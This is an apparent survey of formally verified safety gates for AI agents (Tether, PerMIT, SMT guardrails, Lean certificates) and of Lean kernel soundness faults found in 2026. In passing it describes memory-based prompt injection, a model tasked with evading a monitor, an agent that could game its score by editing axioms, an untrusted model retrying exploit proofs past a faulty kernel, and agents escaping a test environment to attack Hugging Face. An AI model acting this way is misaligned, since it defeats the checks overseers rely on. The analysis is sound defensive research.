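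Sistla and colleagues have a language model write the proofs, which Lean's kernel then checks. If a policy is faulty, the model looks for a counterexample instead. For example, if this policy lacked the rule about network data, one counterexample would be a list with a single action, receiving Secret data, which would take the context from Public to Secret. Lean can confirm this by running the list. If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the question stays open.

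They used this method to prove seven invariants for a policy of 24 rules. One is that the agent can't raise its own privileges after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. Another is that secret data never reaches a host outside the local network.

### From commands to abstract actions

The theorem above is about labels, and a secret could enter the context under a low label if an action moved the data without its label. Tether's full invariant therefore also states that no data labeled Secret at the start flows into the context, with "flows" defined independently of the labels. Proving this also requires showing that the transition rules keep labels accurate as data moves. For example, an upload doesn't change the receiving host's label, so if a local service stored secret data and later returned it, the data would arrive under the service's old label unless another rule blocked that route.

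A larger assumption is that the gate can tell what an action will do. Agents issue shell commands, and the text of a command often doesn't show its effects. Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. It infers the abstract actions from these records and makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits them. The gate can therefore check an action's effects before they become permanent, which Koomullil's postcondition doesn't allow.

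Sistla and colleagues call the mapping from recorded effects to abstract actions a "semantic contract", and their guarantees hold only if it is right. If the inference misses a read, the theorems remain true of the inferred list of actions, but that list doesn't match what the agent did. Nobody has proved the mapping correct, but Sistla and colleagues tested it on randomly generated data flows and against a model told to evade the monitor. Early versions missed hard links, which are second names for the same file.

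Tether treats a possible flow of data as an actual one when the records leave doubt. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first, even when the script wrote something unrelated. A recursive search that opens a secret file counts as having read it. This makes leaks less likely but also blocks some harmless actions.

### What a confirmation authorizes

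*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that keep notes between sessions. A web page that an agent reads today could plant an instruction in those notes that takes effect next week. PerMIT divides the work between two models. One reads the untrusted notes but has no tools. The other plans and calls tools, but it sees untrusted notes only as handles, references it can pass on but not read. Before releasing a value, the gate displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or a verifying model accepts or rejects the value.

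Under the first of two theorems, Action Integrity, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool.

The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs with the same user input, random choices and starting view for the planning model, but different untrusted notes. If everything displayed and decided at the gate is also the same, the planning model behaves identically in both runs. Untrusted notes can therefore influence the model only through what appears at the gate. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't precisely guarantee this kind of property, because its monitor follows one run at a time. PerMIT achieves it by restricting what the planning model can see.

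Both theorems treat a confirmed value as trusted. Jiang and colleagues define trust by where a value came from and who authorized it, not by whether it is true. Both theorems therefore still hold if the user accepts everything without reading it. A confirmation is also broader than a user might expect, since it is tied to a value and a tool but not to a task, a time or an argument's position. If a user has confirmed two account numbers for a transfer tool, one to pay from and one to pay into, a later call could swap them without another confirmation.

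Lean's kernel has checked the core of these theorems for a single user, though the Lean files are so far available only on request. PerMIT also lets users share notes. Once enough users have confirmed an entry for a tool, others can use it with that tool without checking it themselves. Jiang and colleagues give mathematical bounds on the risk that a poisoned entry gets through this process. The bounds depend on how accurately users or their verifying models judge entries, which has to be measured. The single-user theorems don't depend on this accuracy because they don't cover whether the confirmations were wise.

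### Turning actions and policies into logic

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks each action with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. The system turns a proposed action into constraints and tests them against fixed safety axioms. Suppose an axiom caps transfers at 1,000 a day and the agent has already sent 900. Sending 200 more would make the total 1,100, which can't also be at most 1,000, so the gate blocks the transfer. Splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't get around the cap, as long as the state includes the running total.

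Wu and colleagues call such a conflict a logical paradox, although it is an ordinary contradiction between constraints. They also argue that because model behavior is undecidable, a model under attack must be able to reach a forbidden state. This doesn't follow, because some models might be safe even if no algorithm can determine whether any given model is safe. The case for an external gate doesn't depend on this argument.

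The guarantee depends on the agent translating its intentions "losslessly" into constraints. If the action pays an attacker while the constraints describe a payment to the landlord, the solver will correctly approve the constraints even though they misdescribe the action. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by deriving the constraints from the executable action. The user then has to trust the translating program as well as the solver and the axioms.

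Most companies' policies start out as English documents, which adds another translation. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), by three employees of the company Corners, describes a compiler that uses a language model to extract rules from such a document. An ordinary program then looks for rules that cannot work. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated, so no conversation could get past it. Other rules referred to arguments that a tool doesn't have. The program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop because of structural defects.

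These checks find broken rules, but they can't show that a working rule matches the document's meaning. In one of the tests by Yu and colleagues, a rule weaker than its source clause let an attacker's calendar entry through. Sometimes the document itself is ambiguous, and a theorem prover can work with either reading but can't determine which was intended. For example, the airline policy requires the user's confirmation for certain changes, which could mean one confirmation for each change or one for a whole batch. Of the unprotected agent's state-changing calls, 66.3 percent broke the policy on the first reading and 36.8 percent on the second.

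| System | What checks it | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Koomullil's certificates | Lean's kernel, for each run | The model of the state and the choice of conditions |
| Tether | Lean's kernel, once for each policy | The inferred actions and the starting labels |
| PerMIT | Lean's kernel for the single-user core, written proofs for shared notes | The confirmations, and that the gate displays values faithfully |
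| Provably Secure Agent Guardrail | A solver for each action, an argument on paper for the general guarantee | The translation into constraints and the axioms |
| NOMOS | An ordinary program that looks for defective rules, with no proof | That the rules match the written policy |

### Facts a program can look up

The operating system records each file's owner and location. A gate that looks up these facts gets the same answer every time, whatever a document says. But deciding whether text is harmless requires a judgment about its meaning, and an attacker can search for wording that makes a model judge wrongly.

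The difference matters most when attackers can vary their text freely. Yu and colleagues examined nine goals that attackers pursue in a simulated bank. For seven of them, the gate only had to check whether the user had named the target of the action, such as the account to be paid. Rewording the malicious message doesn't change the result of that check. The gate also uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, never the agent's claims.

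But a recorded fact is usually a substitute for what the user cares about. In the file example, the user asked the agent to delete old drafts. The precondition covers the file's age, owner and location, but not whether it is a draft. A signed contract that the user saved in the sandbox 52 days ago would meet every condition. The example leaves the model to judge whether a file is a draft. An operator could require the word "draft" in the file name, but people don't name files consistently. The file's age isn't fully reliable either, because programs on most systems can change the recorded modification time.

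Such substitutes can block legitimate actions and permit harmful ones. The bank rule in NOMOS permits payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. It therefore blocks payment of a genuine bill if the account number appears only on the bill, and it permits a malicious payment that the agent redirects to someone the user paid last month.

In Koomullil's test of an action gate, every unsafe proposal that got past the gate satisfied the conditions in force. One task allowed five deletions, so the gate permitted the first five in a harmful series and blocked the sixth. In another task, the rule for moving files had no condition on age, so the gate let the agent move a recently changed file. Koomullil counts it as an advantage that the log shows which condition was missing. But in this test, the experimenter had already marked the proposals as unsafe. In ordinary use, the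 log would list them among the permitted actions, and somebody would have to notice that they were harmful.

Looked-up facts make action gates safer against harms that the records can express, such as sending a labeled file to an unlisted host or deleting a colleague's document. The hard part is then choosing the conditions and labels. This is an improvement because people can choose them before deployment, have others review them, and search for counterexamples as Tether does. However, a mistake in the conditions or labels recurs on every run until somebody finds it.

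Other harms leave no such record. An agent that inserts malicious code into a file it may edit makes the same kind of change as one that fixes a bug. Sistla and colleagues say Tether can't stop this and suggest adding a trusted language model to classify such actions. The guarantee would then depend on a model's judgment, as it does for a gate on answers.

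## Reading the assumptions off a proof

Lean can list the axioms on which a theorem depends. The command is `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name. It starts from the finished proof term, follows every definition and lemma the term mentions, then everything those mention, and prints each axiom it reaches. The theorem about a gate with a single comparison, `released_within_limit`, needs none:

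```lean
#print axioms released_within_limit
-- 'released_within_limit' does not depend on any axioms
```

Many theorems need some. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026), a page from a Lean course, has an example of each kind. The rule that a + b equals b + a for natural numbers needs no axioms, but the page's proof that every proposition is either true or false uses all three standard ones. Lean's reference manual gives their formal statements:

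| Axiom | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| `propext` | `(a ↔ b) → a = b` | Propositions that imply each other are equal |
| `Quot.sound` | `r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b` | If a relation links two objects, they become equal once we merge linked objects |
| `Classical.choice` | `Nonempty α → α` | If a type has a member, we may pick one |

Lean's *Axioms and Computation* points out that choice produces an object without a way to compute it. A gate can still run, because the compiler discards proofs. The Lean manual calls all three axioms benign and advises users to check that the command reports no others.

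The command inspects a proof from outside the logic. No Lean proposition can express that another proof uses no axioms, so a certificate cannot contain a proof that its own audit is clean. The recipient has to run the command again. According to Koomullil, this takes less than a second and needs a wrapper of under 100 lines of code.

### Missing proofs and compiled answers

In an axiom list, the placeholder `sorry` appears as `sorryAx`. Here it "proves" a false statement, and a second theorem builds on the first:

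```lean
theorem always_within_limit (refuted limit : Nat) : refuted ≤ limit := by
  sorry

theorem nine_within_five : 9 ≤ 5 := always_within_limit 9 5

#print axioms nine_within_five
-- 'nine_within_five' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean prints a warning for the first theorem but not for the second. According to its manual, the blue check marks for a finished proof also appear even if a lemma the proof relies on is incomplete. Somebody who read only the second theorem would see an ordinary one-line proof and would need the axiom list to find the gap.

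`native_decide` adds a less obvious entry to the list. When a statement can be settled by calculation, the tactic `decide` makes the kernel do the calculation step by step, which is slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom that the answer is right. The user then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the compiler is a far larger program.

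*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) proves without `native_decide` that no three consecutive numbers below 10¹⁴ are all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice. A single kernel calculation took 12.6 seconds for numbers up to 10⁸ but ran into memory limits at 10⁹, so Mian and Siddique split the work into thousands of intervals, which took about 46 hours of processor time in total. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) presents 2,627 theorems about the Pokémon trading card game. Its files contain no `sorry` and no axioms of their own, but Ramos and Soria openly state that the main results use `native_decide`, so "no custom axioms" is a weaker claim than "only the three standard axioms".

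Gates have less reason to take the shortcut. Koomullil reports that the kernel rechecks a typical certificate in under a tenth of a second.

An audit should accept only axioms on an approved list, because a search for known bad names can miss new ones. For example, the name of the compiler axiom varies. Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a tool, LeanParanoia, that rejects a `native_decide` proof for using `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. Mian and Siddique's audit, written for Lean 4.30, searches for names containing `_native`. Koomullil's definition of a valid certificate is safer because it rejects any axiom that the certificate has not declared.

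### Four kinds of assumption

Koomullil sorts the axioms into four tiers, according to what it would take to remove them.

| Tier | Example | What the example asserts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard axioms | `propext` | Equivalent propositions are equal | Lean's users accept it |
| Unformalized mathematics | `cauchy_schwarz_sq` | The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a textbook bound on the product of two vectors | Prove it in Lean |
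| Cryptographic assumptions | `HashCollisionResistant` | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, a short fingerprint of a file | Formalize the hash function, according to Koomullil |
| Model or human oracles | `SignedSupportOracle` | The scoring model is right about each claim and passage | No proof can remove it |

Koomullil's Lean files define 22 types of certificate, and the audit covers 46 declarations, meaning named definitions and theorems. Of these, 17 depend on no axioms at all. The other 29 use the standard axioms, ten further named axioms, or both. Three of the ten are mathematical, two are cryptographic, and five are oracles that Koomullil calls persistent. The five oracles assert that:

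- rewordings of a text keep or change its meaning as labeled,
- the scores for support and contradiction are right,
- the atomic claims match the answer,
- the confidence given to each step of a model's reasoning is not too high,
- repeated samples from a model are independent.

Nobody has proved that collisions are hard to find for any standard hash function. Koomullil expects the mathematical and cryptographic axioms to disappear as Lean's libraries grow, but this is too optimistic for the hash axiom, because a formal definition of the hash function would specify only what the function computes.

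One of the mathematical axioms also looks false. It comes from a certificate that limits how far a similarity score can move when someone rewords a query. Under the axiom, `innerProd_sub`, subtracting one vector from another and then taking the inner product with a third gives the same result as taking the inner products first and then subtracting. This is true of vectors of equal length, but Koomullil represents vectors as lists, and the axiom doesn't require the lists to have equal lengths. Lean's subtraction of lists stops at the end of the shorter one, so subtracting the empty list from [1] gives the empty list, whose inner product with [1] is 0. Taking the inner products first gives 1 − 0 = 1. So if `innerProd` has its usual meaning, the axiom implies that 0 = 1, from which Lean can prove any statement.

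Fixing the error only takes an extra condition that the lengths match. The command could not have found the error, because it prints an axiom's name without testing whether the axiom is true. It does show which results the error can affect. The theorem on similarity scores depends on `innerProd_sub`, but the emission-gate lemma doesn't, so a contradiction in that axiom doesn't affect the lemma.

### An oracle as an axiom and as a hypothesis

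A false axiom about an oracle does the same damage. Suppose a model reads a drug label and a patient's record, and flags the patient if their clearance is below the label's minimum. In the following code, the model is right about every pair of numbers except the apixaban case, but the code includes an axiom that it never misses.

```lean
-- The model's verdicts: correct except for 25 and 22.
def flagged (minimum clearance : Nat) : Bool :=
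  decide (clearance < minimum) && !(minimum == 25 && clearance == 22)

axiom oracle_right (minimum clearance : Nat) :
  clearance < minimum → flagged minimum clearance = true

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd (oracle_right 25 22 (by decide)) (by decide)
```

Since 22 is below 25, the axiom implies that the model flags this patient, but the definition of `flagged` implies that it doesn't. `absurd` turns this contradiction into a proof of any proposition `P`, including "9 ≤ 5" and "this gate never releases a false answer". The audit of `anything` lists `oracle_right`, just as it would if the model never erred.

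A false axiom leads to a contradiction in Lean only if Lean contains both the model's wrong verdict and a formal definition of the truth. That definition is easy to write for drug thresholds, because the truth is a comparison of two numbers. Nobody has a formal definition of when two English sentences contradict each other, so a false axiom about that can stay in a file for years without causing an error.

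The alternative is to make the oracle's correctness a hypothesis of the theorem, for the case at hand only:

```lean
theorem within_label (minimum clearance : Nat)
    (right : clearance < minimum → flagged minimum clearance = true)
    (passed : flagged minimum clearance = false) :
    minimum ≤ clearance :=
  Nat.not_lt.mp fun h => by simp [right h] at passed
```

If the model is right about this patient and didn't flag them, the clearance meets the minimum. Applying the theorem to a clearance of 22 would require a proof of `right` for the numbers 25 and 22, and no such proof exists. The theorem still applies to a patient with a clearance of 30, whatever the model got wrong elsewhere. However, `#print axioms` doesn't list the hypothesis, so a reader has to find it in the theorem's statement.

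Koomullil's appendices show a mixture of the two forms. The code for the similarity certificate declares its oracle like this:

```lean
axiom ParaphraseOracle : String -> List String -> List String -> Prop
```

This introduces a predicate without defining it. It can't cause a contradiction, because the predicate could be true of everything. It also doesn't assert that any rewording is faithful. That assertion is a field of the certificate, which requires a proof that the predicate holds for this call's text and rewordings. The answer gate treats its scoring and splitting oracles the same way. An error therefore affects only one call, and the oracle's name still appears in the audit.

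But the name appears whenever a statement mentions the predicate. Koomullil's audit lists `ParaphraseOracle` even for the bare record type, which proves nothing. For the same reason, the emission-gate lemma lists two oracles that its proof never uses. Reservoir describes another tool, gonzalgo, that could distinguish what the statement depends on from what the proof depends on. It finds the shortest path from a theorem to an axiom and labels each step as one or the other.

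The count of five axioms is also incomplete because the predicate is undefined. Filling in the field for a real call requires a proof that the predicate holds, and Lean cannot supply one for a predicate with no definition. Koomullil's worked examples therefore add axioms, such as `example_nli_oracle`, that the oracle is right about one example. Koomullil leaves these out of the five because they belong only to the examples. A system in use would need the same kind of axiom for every answer, or a general axiom that the oracle is always right.

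The general axiom would be harmless but useless while the predicate stays undefined, since no theorem could use it to draw a conclusion about real contradictions. If someone later defined the predicate to prove such a theorem, the axiom would become another `oracle_right`, and one recorded error could make everything provable. An axiom for each call is safer because, if the oracle errs once, an auditor can discard the certificates that list that call's axiom and keep the rest.

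### What an empty list means

An empty axiom list looks like the best possible result, and Koomullil calls it the strongest possible status. It's also easy to obtain:

```lean
structure Action where
  command : String

def Safe (_ : Action) : Prop := True

theorem every_action_safe (a : Action) : Safe a := trivial

#print axioms every_action_safe
-- 'every_action_safe' does not depend on any axioms
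```

The definition makes every action safe, including one whose command wipes the disk. The proof is correct and needs no axioms, because the mistake is in the definition of `Safe`. "Axiom-free" means only that the proof uses nothing beyond Lean's basic rules and the definitions in its statement. Koomullil expresses the same reservation.

The audit also does not cover thresholds. An operator who sets the answer gate's limit on contradicted claims to 1 switches that test off, but the lemma's list of axioms does not change.

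An author can also shorten the list by moving an assumption out of the axioms. Koomullil's action certificates are axiom-free because the precondition, the postcondition and the proofs that they hold are all fields of the record. The system still relies on the assumptions that "the user owns this file" is the right condition and that the recorded owner is the real one, but no axiom names them. If Koomullil had also made the scoring oracle's predicate a field of the answer certificate, the audit would no longer list it, but the system would rely on the model just as much. The audit of the program that selects the best permitted part of an answer already lists only standard axioms, even though in the clinical example the program chooses claims according to the scoring model's verdicts.

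The figure of 17 out of 46 is therefore a poor measure of how much one has to trust. It partly reflects how the author chose to write down the assumptions, and some of the 17 are definitions of record types, which prove nothing by themselves. The list is more useful when it is not empty, because somebody can ask the people who run the system about each name on it.

### Statements that are empty or wrong

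A theorem can also be true because its conditions never hold. Koomullil's printed code for the answer certificate has this defect, because one field requires the three scores to add up to 1 for every claim number i and passage number j. The code looks up the scores with `get!`, which returns a default of 0 past the end of a list of fractions. For an answer with three passages, the field therefore also requires 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 for passage number 1,000. This is false, so nobody can build the record as printed, and every theorem about such records is true because there are none. Koomullil labels the code a sketch and reports a compiled example with three claims, so the full source presumably restricts i and j. But the lemma, its proof and its axiom list would look the same with or without the restriction.

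The remedy is to build one complete example, which shows that the conditions can all hold at once. The example needs its own audit, because someone could build it from an inconsistent axiom even if the conditions contradict each other.

Mathematicians who test language models on theorem proving have met these problems on a larger scale. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, ICML 2026) combines four checks. It lists the axioms, searches the source for forbidden tactics, looks for counterexamples using the statement's negation, and scores how well the formal statement matches the original problem in English.

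The makers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B released 635 proofs for miniF2F, a set of competition problems. The axiom check found no `sorry` in any of them, and no axioms beyond the standard ones and those for trusting the compiler. When the compiler axioms were also disallowed, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs still passed. The other eleven used `native_decide`. The "proofs" released for a third model, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the problem statements followed by `sorry`. The accompanying paper doesn't state this explicitly, but the axiom check would have revealed it.

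The check on meaning gave a much worse result. On the test portion of miniF2F, 15.2 percent of the DeepSeek items had a formal statement that didn't seem to match the problem, even though all of their proofs had passed the strict axiom check. The 15.2 percent is uncertain because it comes from a model that compares sentences, which is another oracle. Yang and colleagues note that it is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotators. That supports the estimate of how common mismatches are, but the two methods could still disagree about which statements are wrong.

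*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examined five widely used collections of Lean problems and produced 4,833 findings. A machine confirmed 398 of them, including counterexamples, theorems with impossible conditions, and unsound axioms. The paper also corrected parts of the collections and found that the faults had raised some scores and lowered others.

A model can make these errors without trying to cheat. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in ordinary language and had them write both the axioms and the proofs. Between 87 and 99 percent of the results compiled, and the paper found no evidence of systematic gaming when one model wrote both. Both models date from 2025, and a result on short logic problems may not carry over to a model under pressure to get an action approved.

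A gate has only a few definitions, and they rarely change, so a person can read all of them. This is an advantage over a collection of problems, which contains hundreds of formal statements.

### Keeping the list honest

Several projects run the audit automatically. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* (2026) records the expected axiom list for each of its 56 declarations. Lean compares these lists with the actual ones whenever someone rebuilds the project, and the build fails if an edit introduces a new axiom. The project also marks where an unproved assumption enters from outside.

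Mian and Siddique run a similar check after every change. To protect the statement as well, they copied the definition of a powerful number byte for byte from Google DeepMind's public collection of formal conjectures. They noted that this definition counts 0 and 1 as powerful, which is harmless because 2 isn't powerful, so no run of three can start at 0 or 1. They also proved that the open conjecture implies their theorems, but this gives less protection than it seems to, since the conjecture would also imply an empty theorem. The copied definition and a statement short enough to read give more protection. There is no public definition of "contradicts" or "safe to delete" to copy, so a gate's author has to write one and persuade others to review it.

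The project unsorry, by agenticsnz, lacks such protection. Its automatic gate for Lean proofs withstood a staged attack that tried to hide a forbidden compiler option by splitting it over two lines. But according to the project's own records, nothing checks whether the statement of a proved theorem matches the goal set for it, so a theorem with a plausible name and an empty statement could get through.

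When a proof takes outside facts as axioms, a project can keep a register that pairs each axiom with its evidence. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, let an AI agent edit Lean proofs to tighten bounds on mathematical constants. Lean is slow at heavy numerical work, so some estimates enter as axioms. Each comes with a calculation in Arb, a software library that computes guaranteed upper and lower limits. A separate evaluator repeats the numerical checks and accepts an edit only if the proof uses only permitted assumptions. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by writing a better number into an axiom, whether or not the number was correct.

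Rerunning Arb is good evidence because the calculation either confirms the bound or doesn't, whereas rerunning a model that scores contradictions only shows whether it repeats its score. Koomullil therefore asks for test results for the five persistent oracles. Each oracle's entry in the register lists the oracle's claim, the supporting evidence, the inputs that evidence covers, and when to test again. The scoring model, for example, needs a comparison with expert labels every month and whenever the model or the document collection changes. Koomullil does not regard a system without this evidence as auditable, even if the kernel accepts all its certificates.

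## How far the proof checker can be trusted

An axiom audit cannot reveal a fault in the kernel, because a bad proof that the kernel wrongly accepts can have the same axiom list as a correct one. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative project in Lean, defines a soundness bug as a kernel fault that lets someone prove a false statement. With such a bug, someone could prove `False`, which should have no proof, and from it prove that any answer satisfies the release rule, whatever its scores.

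### What a small kernel relies on

People usually trust the kernel because it has only a few thousand lines of code. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* (2026) that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. Lean 4's developers then extended the kernel, mostly for speed, with fast arithmetic on large numbers, direct support for nested inductive types (such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees), and a built-in way to read a field of a record. These features introduced some soundness bugs. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* criticizes how much Lean now puts in its kernel, but adds that Isabelle and many other provers have also had soundness bugs.

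The line count also leaves out code that the kernel calls. The kernel runs on Lean's runtime, which manages memory, and it can use GMP, an outside library, for arithmetic on very large numbers. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1, GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can produce unsound results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used GMP 6.1.2 until Lean 4.33.1.

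### What Lean4Lean proves

Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a second checker for Lean proofs, written in Lean. It runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Because Lean is also a theorem prover, Carneiro can prove theorems about the checker's code. He aims to prove that whenever the checker accepts a term as having a given type, the term has that type under the rules of Lean's type theory.

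Carneiro has formalized the basic typing rules and proved some facts about them, for example that the type of a well-typed term is itself well formed. Carneiro also proved that some representative functions of the checker follow these rules. The work exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel, which the developers fixed.

Several parts are missing:

- **Inductive types.** Lean users define lists, records and most other data types this way. Lean4Lean can check such definitions, but its formal theory doesn't yet specify what a valid definition adds to the rules. Carneiro calls this the largest remaining gap on the theoretical side.
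- **Unique typing.** This is the property that a term cannot have two really different types, and the correctness proof needs some form of it. In 2024, Carneiro reported an error in his own earlier proof of it. In a 2025 abstract, Carneiro still had only informal proofs of such properties and would not say with confidence that they were free of errors.
- **The rest of the checker,** and the C++ kernel, which is a separate program.

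Lean4Lean closely follows the code of Lean's C++ kernel, so a proof about one is also evidence about the other. This similarity also makes Lean4Lean less useful as an independent check, because it can contain the same mistakes as the kernel.

Testing can't close these gaps. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) distinguishes showing that a statement has a proof, which takes only one checked proof, from showing that a program has no exploit, which is a claim about every possible input and can't be settled by any finite list of passed tests. The claim that the kernel has no faults is also about every possible input, so only a completed proof about the kernel would rule out further faults.

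### The faults of July and August 2026

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness faults in four releases between 22 July and 21 August 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1, exploiting it requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect comparator, a tool that works from an exported copy of the proof and that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest.

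The second fault let Lean accept a proof of `False`. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`. The Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, gives the sequence of events. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

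Version 4.33.0, of 10 August, repaired three more soundness faults, one of which Lean marks as affecting comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported another three, which he had found using the company's internal models. Version 4.33.1, of 21 August, was the first to include repairs for these. Lean describes the repairs again in the notes for version 4.34.0, of 14 September, as the result of adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent turned one of Selsam's three faults into two different exploits.

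| First repaired in | Fault | Repair | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | The kernel did not check one kind of definition for stray variables | It now applies the check it already used for other definitions | comparator unaffected |
| 4.32.2 | Some arguments in nested inductive types escaped type checking | The kernel checks them | comparator and Lean4Lean affected, nanoda not |
| 4.33.0 | The kernel failed to recognize some types as propositions | It recognizes them | comparator affected |
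| 4.33.1 | The result of an equality test could depend on earlier tests | The kernel stores each result separately | nanoda caught both exploits |
| 4.33.1 | A test for propositions answered "no" when it should have rejected the term | The kernel rejects the term | nanoda affected, Lean4Lean believed unaffected |
| 4.33.1 | A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | The runtime freezes the counter at its limit | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime unaffected |

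The two faults missing from the table, one in Lean's module system and one in the naming of internal types, did not affect comparator. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes another fault, outside the kernel in Lean's text-handling code, that made the editor display a nonsense proof of the theorem as checked.

At least one of the kernel faults was old. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every Lean 4 release before 4.32.2 as affected by the fault behind the Collatz disproof. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. If so, the sudden run of reports reflects better searching more than a worse kernel. The reports don't show how many faults remain. The developers have also added precautions, such as making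 the kernel check the rules it generates for each inductive type, which it used to install unchecked.

### One proof, or a new proof with every answer

According to the Lean project, only deliberately constructed input can trigger the three faults that OpenAI reported. The faults matter to anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to developers who only check their own code. For some gates the proofs come from an untrusted source, and for others the developers check only their own code.

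If developers prove once that a gate obeys its rule and then run the gate as an ordinary program, the proof checker's kernel takes no part in later decisions. A fault in the kernel matters only if the original proof depended on it, which is unlikely for a proof about sums and thresholds. Once the kernel is repaired, the developers can run the proof through it again. If the proof passes, the fault did not affect the result.

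In the other design, an untrusted model supplies a new proof with every answer, and the gate releases the answer if the kernel accepts the proof, which makes the kernel part of the gate. A model that is allowed to retry after each rejection will keep trying until something passes, and a kernel fault gives it another way to pass. The model may not have to discover the fault itself. Kumar's disproof is public, so an attacker could plant a working exploit in a document the model reads and hope the model copies it.

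Models can carry out searches of this kind. Kang and Kim discuss the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents chained previously unknown vulnerabilities, left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were working on exploitation tasks with their production safeguards off, so the incident is better evidence of ability than of how a model would behave when asked for a medical answer.

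Jiang and colleagues proved the single-user core of PerMIT once, and the general Lean theorems in *Alignment Contracts* also don't need a new proof for each action. EG-VAR is at the other extreme, because a language model writes a Lean proof for every answer and gets several attempts. Koomullil's certificates for language-model pipelines also go through the kernel on every run. They are less exposed than EG-VAR if a fixed program writes the proofs and the model supplies only scores and text, because the model has little control over what the kernel reads.

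The patent system combines both designs. Koomullil proved once that the program for the basic coverage score issues only valid certificates. For the system's other uses, unverified programs would produce the certificates, and the kernel would have to reject any invalid ones.

Tether falls in between, because a language model writes its proofs, but only once for each policy, before the policy goes into use. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, use AI provers in a similar way to verify cryptographic code. They wrote in May 2026 that because the kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". The faults repaired that summer show that this claim was too strong. Still, developers have time to run a stored proof through several checkers and to check it again after each repair. If a gate instead checks a new proof for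 each answer, an answer with a false proof may reach a patient before anyone learns of the fault.

A gate that calls the kernel must also handle the possibility that the kernel never finishes. Carneiro points out that Lean's type theory contains terms on which a checker could run forever. Lean4Lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. A gate needs a similar limit and must treat a timeout as a rejection.

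### Second checkers and pinned versions

Replaying a proof means submitting the finished term to a checker again, separately from the program that produced it. *The Equational Theories Project* did this with two tools, lean4checker and Lean4Lean. The first sends everything through the official kernel from scratch. That can catch tampering with Lean's record of accepted theorems, but not a fault in the kernel, since the same kernel does the checking.

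A separately written checker gives more protection. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Lean's developers run a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit a checker. According to a 2026 presentation from the Lean project, disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Somebody still has to investigate each disagreement, because some are intentional. Lean4Lean, for example, has a list of deliberate differences from the official kernel, according to its Reservoir page.

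If a gate releases an answer only when two checkers accept the proof, a false proof has to get past both. This is much harder, but Kumar's disproof did it by using two unrelated bugs, one in the official kernel and one in a week-old version of nanoda. Another developer had reported the nanoda bug separately, and Bailey's current version already contained the fix. The developers concluded that independent checking still works, provided both checkers are up to date.

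Two checkers can also share a bug, even when different people wrote them in different languages, so we can't estimate the risk of a joint failure by multiplying their individual probabilities of failure. nanoda accepted the bogus proof based on the faulty test for propositions. It has also had serious bugs of its own. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* records that nanoda accepted another false proof because it could compare a submitted set of rules with itself.

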